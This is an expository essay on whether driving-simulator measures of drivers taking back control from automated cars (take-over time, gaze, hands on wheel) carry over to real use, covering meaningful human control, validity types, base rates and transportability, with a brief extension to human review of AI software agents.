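# Ecological validity of simulator-based measures of human control in deployed systems

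## What is measured, and what it is meant to show

Ecological validity is the degree to which a measure's results in a study also hold where people use the system. This matters in practice for automated cars because most of what researchers know about drivers taking back control comes from driving simulators. In a typical trial, a volunteer sits in a mock-up of a car and reads something on a tablet while the simulated vehicle drives itself along a motorway. A stationary car appears ahead, a warning sounds, and about three seconds later the volunteer brakes or steers around it. If most volunteers manage this with a few seconds to spare, the car's maker may conclude, or a regulator may accept, that drivers of that car are in control of it.

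*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, cites an earlier review in which 87 take-over times averaged 2.96 seconds. At the extremes, participants in one experiment braked on average 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared, while those in another, who were given a one-minute countdown, took 19.8 seconds. Almost all of the 129 studies used a simulator. Their results can support a conclusion about control only if drivers take about as long on the road, even after half a year of uneventful commuting, and if taking over quickly is a sign of control, which depends on what control means.

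### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it for the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave a philosophical account of the principle and extended it to cars. In this wider use, the principle requires that people stay in control of, and responsible for, what an automated system does, even when they do not operate it directly.

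A human's presence alone does not meet the requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator whose only job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator causally influences the outcome but lacks the information or the options to steer it. A driver who brakes when a buzzer sounds closely resembles this operator.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person has the control over an action that responsibility requires if the process behind the action can respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise, and if that process is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include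 machines, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

**Tracking** is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. They take a strict sense of "responds" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It means that if the reasons or the facts had been different, the behaviour would have been different to match. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The relevant people need not include the driver on every point. Traffic law reflects legislators' reasons, and an automated car should obey it whatever its owner would prefer.

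**Tracing** is the condition that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also sees that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon. The same could happen with a car if an engineer knows where the lane-keeping fails but the owner, who answers for the crash, does not.

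On this account, tracing involves the psychology of drivers, because designers have to find out when drivers are in practice "able and motivated to do their part". Timing drivers in a simulator is much better suited to measuring ability than motivation. Zhang and colleagues themselves name the distinction between the two as a subject for new research, and interviews with Tesla users are directly relevant to motivation.

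From 2017 to 2021, a group at Delft University of Technology turned the two conditions into claims about what drivers do and what they must be able to do. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) used an old division of human performance into three types. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like holding a lane. Rule-based behaviour applies something learned, like giving way. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. They used European standards for driver skills and road rules to assess how much of each type every level of automation still requires. As automation rises, the need for skills and rules falls quickly and unevenly, while the need for knowledge-based behaviour, which drivers get little chance to practise, grows. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that higher automation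 currently demands behaviour that drivers cannot feasibly provide.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), the project's closing synthesis, adds a scoring table for tracing. Assessors rate each person involved from 0 to 5 on four aspects: how far they exert operational control, how involved they are, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility for it. Each aspect gets the highest score that anyone received on it, and the lowest of these four scores is the final score. A car that either a human or the software can drive scored 5 and 4 on the first two aspects but 2 on both kinds of understanding, so its final score was 2.

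As described, the table takes the best score for each aspect from whoever has it, so an engineer's understanding and an owner's sense of responsibility could combine into a high total, even though the 2018 account counts that split as a failure of tracing. The scores are also assessors' judgements and involve no observation of drivers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge such limits, writing that ideas like reason-responsiveness are not meant for quantification and will keep a qualitative element. The pandemic reduced a planned large simulator study to two trials with one participant each, and feedback from real-world pilots was limited. The eleven Dutch driving examiners they consulted complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. The examiners also urged that monitoring the automation should not be a key part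 of the driver's task.

Three years later, Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still finds that the concept gives too little explicit guidance for practice. Calvert treats control as something that changes with use, and expects it to improve with drivers' experience and training. If control does change with use, for better or worse, a measurement from a driver's first encounter with a system describes control only at that stage.

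### Assisted and automated driving

The driver's expected role, and therefore what a measure of the driver can show, depends on the kind of automation. The usual scale is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE, an American engineering body. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels describe the role that the design expects of the person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

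Two of the levels matter most for questions of control. In **assisted driving (Level 2)**, the car steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. In **automated driving (Level 3)**, the car drives itself in set conditions, and the driver may look away but must resume driving when the car issues a **take-over request**. At Level 2 there may be no such signal, because the driver is supposed to notice the hazard unaided. An eye-tracker records the same thing at both levels when a driver reads a message for ten seconds, but this is ordinary use at Level 3 and a breach of the driver's duty at Level 2.

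*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, makes the duty a legal requirement for Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the car must check the driver's hands and eyes. The original 2024 text sets time limits for these checks. Above 10 km/h, the car must ask for hands on the wheel after at most five seconds without them, or up to five seconds later if it can confirm that the driver is looking where they should. It must ask the driver to look at the road after at most five seconds of looking elsewhere, and add sound or vibration within another three seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car instructs them to take the controls and eventually stops itself. To count as visually engaged again, the driver must look back at a relevant area for long enough to suit the situation, and for at least 200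 milliseconds.

A fifth of a second is enough to point the eyes at something, but it may not be enough to understand a traffic scene. UNECE concedes in the same regulation that monitoring systems cannot at present directly assess cognitive disengagement, in which a driver's hands and eyes are in place but their attention is elsewhere. It also expects supervision to worsen over time, because the better the system is, the more a driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they are likely to watch it. Calvert hopes for the opposite, an improvement with experience. Both are plausible, and a single session cannot show which is right.

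### The measures

A **control measure** is anything observable that is used as a sign that a person is able and ready to supervise or correct a system. Zhang and colleagues describe taking over as a sequence in which the driver perceives a signal, works out what it means, chooses a response, returns hands and feet to the controls, and then brakes or steers. Several of the usual measures record when one of these steps happens, and the others measure the result or the driver's state of mind.

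| Control measure | What it records | What researchers or regulators take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Take-over time | Seconds from a take-over request, or from a hazard, to the first effective control action | The driver can resume control in time |
| Quality of the manoeuvre | Braking force, swerving, distance kept from the obstacle | The driver understood the situation and handled it |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, for how long, and how soon they return to the road | The driver is paying attention |
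| Hands on the wheel | Contact with the wheel, or the time until contact | The driver is physically ready to steer |
| Secondary-task response | Speed and accuracy in answering an extra signal, such as a small light or a buzz | The driver has attention to spare |
| Self-report | Answers about trust, workload, alertness or understanding | The driver's state of mind, and whether trust fits what the system can do |

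The entries in the middle column are fairly secure, but those in the right-hand column are inferences. For example, take-over time, the most common of these measures, depends partly on the "time budget", the number of seconds that experimenters set in advance between the request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit. In the review that Zhang and colleagues cite for the average of 2.96 seconds, studies with budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds had mean take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Liang et al. (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that longer budgets generally go with longer take-over times and better take-overs, so a slower take-over is not necessarily worse. Our volunteer's three seconds therefore reflects both the volunteer and the time budget the experimenter chose.

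Take-over time also doesn't measure how well the driver carries out the manoeuvre. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on the meta-analysis they helped carry out, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that the analysis covered the time and not the quality of take-overs, and that its averages can hide much slower individuals. They point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A mean of three seconds could therefore include a few drivers who would have crashed.

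These measures have long been used outside the laboratory. UNECE requires manufacturers to allow for the driver's potential reaction time when they show that a Level 2 car stays controllable, and it makes monitoring of the driver's gaze and hands a condition of approval. Euro NCAP, the European consumer car safety programme, grades assisted-driving systems partly on "driver engagement", which includes driver monitoring. In a study, a researcher records gaze and the participant mostly forgets about it. A production car uses gaze to trigger warnings, and an owner who finds them tiresome has months to learn what stops them. A glance at the road might then indicate a wish to stop the warnings rather than attention to driving.

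### Two senses of ecological validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" with a narrower meaning than it has now. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Brunswik was interested in how organisms use cues to cope with uncertain surroundings. For instance, the size of an object's image on the retina is an unreliable cue to its distance. In his sense, a cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the thing it stands for, in the environment where the organism lives. The correlation depends on the environment, so a cue such as snow, which was a very good cue to wolves in one collection of photographs, can be worthless elsewhere.

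Most researchers now use "ecological validity" to mean whether an experiment's results generalise to real settings. Holleman and colleagues think this use has done harm, because people who call an experiment ecologically invalid seldom say which definition they mean or how they judged it, and because "the real world" is too vague for anyone to say whether results hold there. They recommend that researchers name the particular context they care about. Brunswik had asked for much the same in what he called representative design, where researchers specify the situations they want to draw conclusions about and then sample their test situations from them, as they would sample people from a population.

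Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, accepts both uses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. This seems right for control measures. Suppose that drivers in a simulator who look at the road are nearly always thinking about it, because the session is short, the situation is new and they know that something is going to happen. Gaze is a good cue to attention in that simulator. If the same drivers can look at the road while planning dinner a few months later, gaze has become a much weaker cue, and better simulator graphics would not have revealed this.

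Holleman and colleagues advise naming the context. Here it is a privately owned car in its second or tenth month of use, with a system that seldom fails and a driver who has their own reasons for looking away. Ecological validity concerns whether a measure means the same thing in the field as it does in the simulator. Whether any control measure captures responsiveness to reasons at all is a separate question.

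Today's sense of ecological validity applies to comparisons of simulators with test tracks and public roads. Researchers divide it further into absolute validity (the same values) and relative validity (the same direction or order of effects). Brunswik's sense applies to research on sustained attention, which examines whether looking at the road still indicates that drivers notice what is there after a long uneventful period. Long field studies need both senses, because over months drivers may change their behavior, and the same behavior may come to mean something different. Brunswik's sense also applies to interviews about motives, because camera footage doesn't show whether a driver who looks away has drifted off or has decided that this stretch of road is safe.

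Software agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer while a person reviews or approves it. The reviewer has no steering wheel to hold and often never takes over. Researchers therefore first need to address ecological validity in Brunswik's sense by finding out which observable acts, such as clicking "approve" or spending ten minutes reading the changes, are associated with having noticed an error. They can then ask whether the results of an experiment on such acts carry over to the office.

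## What has to stay the same for a measure to carry over

A car maker working on a take-over request may want to know which of two warning sounds works better and how many seconds of notice drivers need. Suppose everyone reacts a second faster in the maker's simulator than they would on the road. The maker can still pick the right sound, as long as the one that works better in the simulator also works better on the road. But if it sets the notice period from the same data, drivers will get too little time.

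*Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (Blaauw, 1982) compared a simulator with a real car on straight roads and distinguished two kinds of validity. A simulator measure has **absolute validity** if it gives the same values as on the road, and **relative validity** if only the direction or order of effects is the same.

Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2015), in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, note that later researchers disagree about how much relative validity requires. Blaauw required only that differences between conditions have the same order and direction in the simulator and on the road. Others, including Klüver and colleagues, also require them to be the same size, so a warning that saves half a second in the simulator must save half a second on the road. Klüver and colleagues consider relative validity sufficient for most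 driving studies, which compare conditions. Setting take-over request times, or thresholds for an assistance system to step in, requires absolute validity.

| Decision | What has to carry over from the simulator |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two warning designs | The order of the two designs |
| Judging whether the better design is worth its cost | The size of the difference between them |
| Setting a time limit or a pass mark | The values themselves, including those of the slowest drivers |
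| Deciding whether a particular person is fit to drive | The order of individual drivers |

A simulator can produce plausible averages and still rank individual drivers incorrectly. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and drove two simulators. The simulators largely agreed with each other, and harder scenarios had the expected effects, but drivers' simulator scores were largely unrelated to their performance on the road. Different kinds of error on the road were also only weakly related to one another, so there may be no single driving ability on which a simulator could rank drivers.

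### A seven-second limit (invented example)

Suppose that drivers have a time budget of seven seconds, and that take-over times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most times are then fairly short, with a long tail of slow ones. The share of drivers who are late is

1 − Φ((ln 7 − ln m) / s)

where m is the median time, s is the log-spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

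In the simulator, the median is 2.5 seconds and the log-spread is 0.4, so about 0.5% of drivers are late. On the road, the median is 3.5 seconds and the log-spread is 0.6, so about 12% are late, some 25 times the share in the simulator. The longer median alone would raise the late share to only about 4%, and so would the wider spread alone.

Now suppose that the maker tries a new warning that makes everyone 20% quicker in both settings.

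| | Simulator: median | Simulator: late | Road: median | Road: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old warning | 2.5 s | 0.5% | 3.5 s | 12% |
| New warning | 2.0 s | 0.09% | 2.8 s | 6% |

The new warning is better in both settings, so the simulator has relative validity in Blaauw's sense, and the maker would choose correctly. (The simulator lacks relative validity in the stricter sense, because the new warning saves 0.5 seconds at the median in the simulator and 0.7 on the road.) But if a warning passes only when at most 1% of drivers are late, both warnings pass in the simulator and fail on the road.

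The maker would learn little about the slow drivers from a small trial in any case. If 0.5% of drivers are late in the simulator, a trial with 50 volunteers has a 78% chance of including none of them. The estimate of 0.5% would then depend on the curve the researchers fitted to everyone else.

### Physical and behavioural fidelity

One way to try to close the gap is to build a more realistic simulator. **Physical fidelity** is how closely the equipment reproduces a car and a road, including the controls, the picture and the motion. **Behavioural fidelity** is how closely people's driving in the simulator matches their driving on the road. *Making Driving Simulators More Useful for Behavioral Research* (Philips and Morton, 2015) summarises a US government project that recreated two real roundabouts and the entrance to a small Iowa town in four simulators. Overall, the simulators with high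 physical fidelity also had high behavioural fidelity and gave good estimates of average speed, but their motion systems made no consistent difference.

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, which covers 44 comparisons with real driving, found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's fidelity and its validity. Klüver and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers did better, or found the simulator more realistic, when it reproduced 60 to 70% of a car's sideways motion instead of all of it.

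Validity also varies between measures in the same type of simulator. According to *Driving simulator validity*, a survey from the Dutch research institute TNO, mid-level simulators generally have absolute validity for drivers' choice of route but only relative validity for speed and lateral control. Calling a simulator valid therefore means little unless one names the behaviour. Philips and Morton also describe equations that convert speeds in a simulator into likely speeds on the road. Such an equation could make up for a lack of absolute validity, but fitting it requires road data on the same behaviour.

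The road drives in these comparisons are unusual. When Klüver and colleagues tested drivers in a real Mercedes, a professional driving instructor sat next to the driver and the experimenter sat in the back. A simulator that matched those drives perfectly would reproduce how people drive with two observers in the car.

### From a simulator score to control in daily use

A good simulator score shows that a car's owners are in control of it in daily use only if at least five assumptions hold.

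1. **Drivers have the same task.** Experimenters often decide when volunteers look at the tablet, whereas owners can save their messages for an empty stretch of road. If the task differs, the score describes a situation that may seldom arise in daily use. This can make drivers look worse than they are as well as better.

2. **Drivers are in the same state.** In Klüver and colleagues' study, average sleepiness was about 18% in the real car and 27 to 29% in the five simulators, and the simulator groups scored two to four times as high for simulator sickness. Researchers who test inattention detectors commonly ask people to act drowsy or to do artificial tasks at set times. As *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out, nothing guarantees that this resembles natural inattention. If the state differs, both the typical response and the spread of responses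 can shift, as they did in the seven-second example.

3. **The stakes are the same.** A crash in a simulator does the driver no harm, and avoiding discomfort may matter more to them. Klüver and colleagues cite a helicopter-simulator study in which 67% of the pilots who reported sickness changed how they flew to avoid unpleasant manoeuvres. If the stakes differ, a score may show what people can do but say little about what they will bother to do on an ordinary Tuesday.

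4. **Failures are equally frequent.** A simulator session may include several failures in an hour, while a car may go for months without one. If failures are rarer in the field, drivers expect them less, so their responses may be slower. Rarity also changes how often an alarm is right, even if the alarm works exactly as before.

5. **The measure has the same link to the outcome.** If this assumption fails, drivers can score well and still crash. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes, after which the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object.

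Some of these failures are more serious than others. If higher stakes make everyone react 20% faster on the road than in the simulator, a time limit from the simulator will be wrong, but the ranking of two warnings will still hold. If the link between measure and outcome breaks, the ranking becomes worthless too, because the design that keeps drivers' eyes on the road longer may prevent no more crashes. Victor and colleagues found a similar result: reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but did not prevent the crashes.

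### Rare lapses (invented example)

Suppose an inattention alarm detects 90% of lapses and also goes off in 5% of attentive moments. In the simulator, volunteers are inattentive in 20% of moments, so 1,000 moments include 200 lapses and 800 attentive moments. The alarm goes off in 180 of the lapses and 40 of the attentive moments, so 180 of its 220 alarms, or about 82%, are correct.

On the road, lapses make up only 1% of moments. Out of 10,000 moments, 100 are lapses, and the alarm catches 90. But it also goes off in 495 of the 9,900 attentive moments, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

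h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of moments that are lapses (the base rate). To be right 82% of the time on the road, the alarm would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% instead of 5%.

The hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both settings, so by those measures absolute validity is perfect. Yet more than five out of six of the alarms an owner gets are wrong, and the owner might reasonably start to ignore them. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about collision warnings. Because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen.

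The same arithmetic is delaying a US regulation. US law requires a standard for technology that detects drunk drivers and stops or limits the car. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cites estimates of 227 billion car trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year. NHTSA warns that even a detector with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. That estimate may be too low. If the detector was wrong on 0.1% of all trips, it would make about 227 million errors a year, and only about 36% of the drivers it stopped would be impaired.

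A false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the intervals being counted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms that predict when drivers will disengage the automation. At one setting, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% for short intervals but 10.0% for the longer windows that contained them. Neither number is a rate per hour of driving, which is what an owner would notice. In the invented example, the alarm would sound falsely about 18 times an hour on the road if a "moment" lasts ten seconds, and about three times an hour if it lasts a minute.

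### Transporting a result between populations

When two settings differ in known ways, it is sometimes possible to correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this transporting a result. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, one can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, weight it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up:

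P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do(x)" means that experimenters assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of drivers under 60 and 10% of those over 60 take over late in a simulator. If 10% of the volunteers are over 60, the overall share is 2.8%. If 40% of the car's owners are over 60, the share corrected for age is 5.2%. If the owners' ages are unknown, researchers can still try a range of plausible age mixes and see how much the result changes. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) develops this approach for medical trials.

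*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists the conditions for reweighting to work. Researchers must have measured every factor that changes the treatment's effect and differs between the two settings. Every kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of being in the study. The treatment and the way of measuring the outcome must be the same in both settings, and taking part in the study must not itself change the effect.

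Age is easy to measure in both settings, and simulator studies can recruit older drivers. But if drivers respond differently after ten months with the car, a study of one-hour sessions has no experienced drivers for a researcher to weight more heavily. Degtiar and Rose observe that most methods correct only for differences between people, and assume that the setting, treatment and outcome do not differ in ways that matter. Most of the concern about control measures is over differences in setting, treatment and outcome.

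Researchers can also choose the wrong z. In one example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect of its own. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker will tend to be younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill, and may react differently to the treatment. Matching new and experienced drivers on gaze could mislead researchers in the same way.

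The simple formula above no longer gives the right answer when z lies on the path from treatment to outcome. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, cholesterol predicts heart disease, so drug makers look for ways to lower cholesterol directly. The population's cholesterol levels then change, and z now depends on the treatment. A similar problem arises with gaze once regulators make it a condition of approval, because car makers then have a reason to increase the time drivers spend looking at the road by whatever means works. Whether this also makes drivers safer depends on the link that failed on Victor and colleagues' test track.

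*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) recommends transportability methods for controlled experiments in software engineering, but leaves applying them to real cases for later work. When the treatment is an AI tool, it may soon change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists rapidly changing systems and short artificial tasks among the threats to generalising, and advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

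### Must a study be representative?

No study fully represents the people and places its results are meant for, so requiring everything to stay the same would rule out every experiment. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, argue that scientific studies should not even aim at representativeness. They note that immunologists do not worry about whether their hamsters are typical. On this view, a simulator study that shows how people take back control is good science even if no owner ever drives in the simulated conditions.

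But Rothman and colleagues make an exception for opinion polls and public-health applications, and a time limit for take-overs is closer to a public-health application than to immunology. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) similarly argue in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* that an unusual sample can be better for understanding how an effect depends on other factors, but that estimating the effect in a particular population normally requires a representative sample.

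They also show that such a sample is representative enough if the same causes produce the outcome in both settings and the other causes that could distort the effect are distributed in the same way. Other differences, such as the colour of the simulator's seats, don't matter, and nor does the make of the car if it has no influence on how drivers respond. By the same reasoning, critics who dismiss a result as "only a simulator" still need to name a difference that would change it. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers like to list threats to validity, which makes them look prudent, but seldom state the assumptions under which a result would carry over.

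This reply seems right to me in principle, but it may be of limited help in practice.

 

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes an "extrapolator's circle", in which justifying a transfer requires researchers to know so much about the target population that they could work out the effect from the target alone. To show that simulator times hold for owners in their tenth month, for example, researchers might have to time those owners, and would then no longer need the simulator. The problem is most serious for time limits and pass marks, which depend on exact values. Choosing between two warnings requires less knowledge of the road, because researchers only need good reason to think that nothing there would reverse their ranking.

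## Simulator experiments on taking back control

Researchers mostly use one kind of simulator experiment to study how much notice drivers need before taking back control. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran the version that many later studies follow. They compared warnings of five and seven seconds to find out how early a car must alert a driver who has stopped watching the road.

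### The standard experiment

Gold and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in a full-size car mock-up on a motion platform. After a practice drive, the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told participants the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless a take-over request sounded. Participants worked on a visual search task for 30 seconds at a time, with a minute's break in between. The task had a running score to keep them absorbed.

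After about 14 minutes, while the participant was busy with the task, a tone sounded and an icon lit up behind the steering wheel. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident that blocked the lane ahead. The accident was five seconds away for half the participants and seven seconds away for the rest. They could stop or steer around it through the middle lane, which was free.

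Cameras, an eye tracker and sensors in the controls recorded when the participant looked away from the task, looked at the road, touched the wheel and first braked or steered. Gold and colleagues counted an action as deliberate only if it moved the brake pedal by at least 10% or the steering wheel by at least 2 degrees, because smaller movements may just steady the car. They compared these participants with 13 other employees who drove the same route manually and got no warning.

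Drivers given five seconds' notice first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds' notice, they first braked after 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65 seconds. So drivers who braked used about half of the extra two seconds before acting and had the rest for the manoeuvre. Three people in the five-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

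Even with seven seconds to take back control, participants braked or swerved harder than manual drivers who had the same time to react, with peaks averaging 5.7 m/s² against 1.8 m/s². Only a minority of those taking over looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot, and Gold and colleagues note that another vehicle there could have caused a crash.

Gold and colleagues excluded four of the 32 participants because the eye tracker showed that they had noticed the accident and therefore reacted differently. Excluding them makes sense in a test of the worst case, in which the driver is fully distracted, but it discards data from people who noticed the hazard unaided, which is the driver's job in assisted driving (Level 2).

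### What 129 experiments found

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 520 mean take-over times from 4,556 participants. The average take-over time is 2.72 seconds. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the other 124 used simulators.

The most informative results come from comparisons within a study, where researchers changed one thing and kept the simulator, the scenario and the rest of the procedure the same.

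| Change | Average effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| A visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| A take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second take-over instead of a first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound instead of a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |
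| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| A request that drivers can anticipate* | −0.54 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

These differences are useful even if they have only relative validity. Zhang and colleagues concede that simulator times may not match those on the road, but they think the effects may still go in the same direction. If so, a designer could reasonably conclude that a warning needs sound and that drivers shouldn't hold a tablet when they may have to act fast.

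The one-second gain at the second take-over is a problem for anyone who wants to use the averages themselves. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the averages include practised responses. An owner whose car has driven without trouble since spring is more like a participant at the first take-over, and perhaps slower still. (An owner whose car hands back control at every motorway exit gets plenty of practice, though not at emergencies.)

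Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. They suggest that take-over times largely reflect motivation rather than biological limits. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may also be more cautious and so take over promptly even when they don't need to.

Zhang and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation of take-over times. A condition that slows the typical driver therefore tends to make take-over times more variable, and probably produces more very late ones. But the reported averages omit participants who never reacted, and the researchers warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget. They could not analyse drowsiness or the length of the automated drive because too few papers documented them, so the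 largest synthesis of take-over times provides no evidence on whether long exposure makes drivers slower.

### Take-overs without an emergency

Most take-overs in a working Level 3 car would be routine. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes emergency from non-emergency take-overs. An emergency take-over begins with an event such as an obstacle in the lane, and the car may not issue a request. In a non-emergency take-over, the car issues a request and drivers resume control at their own pace.

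Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers with no hazard ahead and no deadline. In their simulator, 26 people travelled at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic, either watching the system or reading a newspaper. When the car prompted them to take over, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those reading were slower than those watching, and their times varied more.

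Rare requests cannot explain the slow responses, because the prompts came every 30 to 45 seconds. People who expect to take over again within a minute and still take 25 seconds have probably decided that there is no hurry. They may want to finish a sentence, put the newspaper away and check the mirrors first. A long take-over time is a sign of trouble in an emergency, but when nothing is urgent it may reflect careful driving.

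In the University of Southampton's press release on the experiment, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a seven-second lead time, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly during a routine handover. Stanton urges designers to allow for the full range of response times instead of the mean or median. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that median takeover times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure, depending on what else drivers are doing.

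Liang et al. found that researchers have recommended time budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed the calculation, take-over time, which ends at the driver's first action, was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget left an average of 6 seconds after that. Drivers therefore need most of the notice for what they do after their first action, which take-over time does not measure. Liang et al. propose that cars predict each driver's take-over time and add a buffer, because no fixed budget suits everyone.

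### A critique from inside the field

In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) estimated that researchers had published at least 200 such experiments. They concluded that the paradigm is largely a mere convenience. De Winter had worked on the meta-analysis and Stanton on the newspaper experiment, and they admitted to having taken part in this research enthusiastically for years.

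Critics' first complaint is that participants are usually asked to take back control, while drivers on the road often are not. In the meta-analysis, 93% of the take-over times followed such a request. But in records of 159,840 disengagements by self-driving test vehicles in the United States, humans started about three quarters. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, an assisted-driving system, the car missed the hazard and issued no request.

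The test-vehicle figure is weaker evidence than it looks because safety drivers are trained to step in early, so some of them will have acted before a request that was about to come. People started three quarters of the disengagements, but the share of failures that the car would never have noticed could be much lower. A later test of two production cars, reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), also supports the complaint. Both cars issued requests when they reached their steering limits, but on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, which would have been too late for almost everyone in the simulator studies to respond.

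De Winter and colleagues also doubt that the scenario is realistic. To give seven seconds' notice of an obstacle at 120 km/h, a car has to recognise it 233 metres ahead, and they ask why a car that can do that wouldn't just brake.

Third, De Winter and colleagues argue that participants had little opportunity to become tired or drowsy, so average take-over times of one to four seconds may be too optimistic. In the 91 experiments with usable data, the average driving time per participant was 50.9 minutes, including practice, and the median was 36 minutes. Many participants went through several take-overs in that time. De Winter and colleagues quote a 1999 comment by the researcher Eugene Farber, who saw no rational basis for assuming any relationship between how alert people are in such a simulator and how alert they would be in a real automated car.

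They also argue that much of the work was unnecessary. Reviews from the 1930s already showed that drivers release the accelerator in about 0.25 seconds in a stationary test but need up to 1.65 seconds when the situation is demanding or distracting. A well-known 2000 review of braking times covers expectancy, age, urgency and mental load, yet only 5 of the 119 publications in the meta-analysis cite it.

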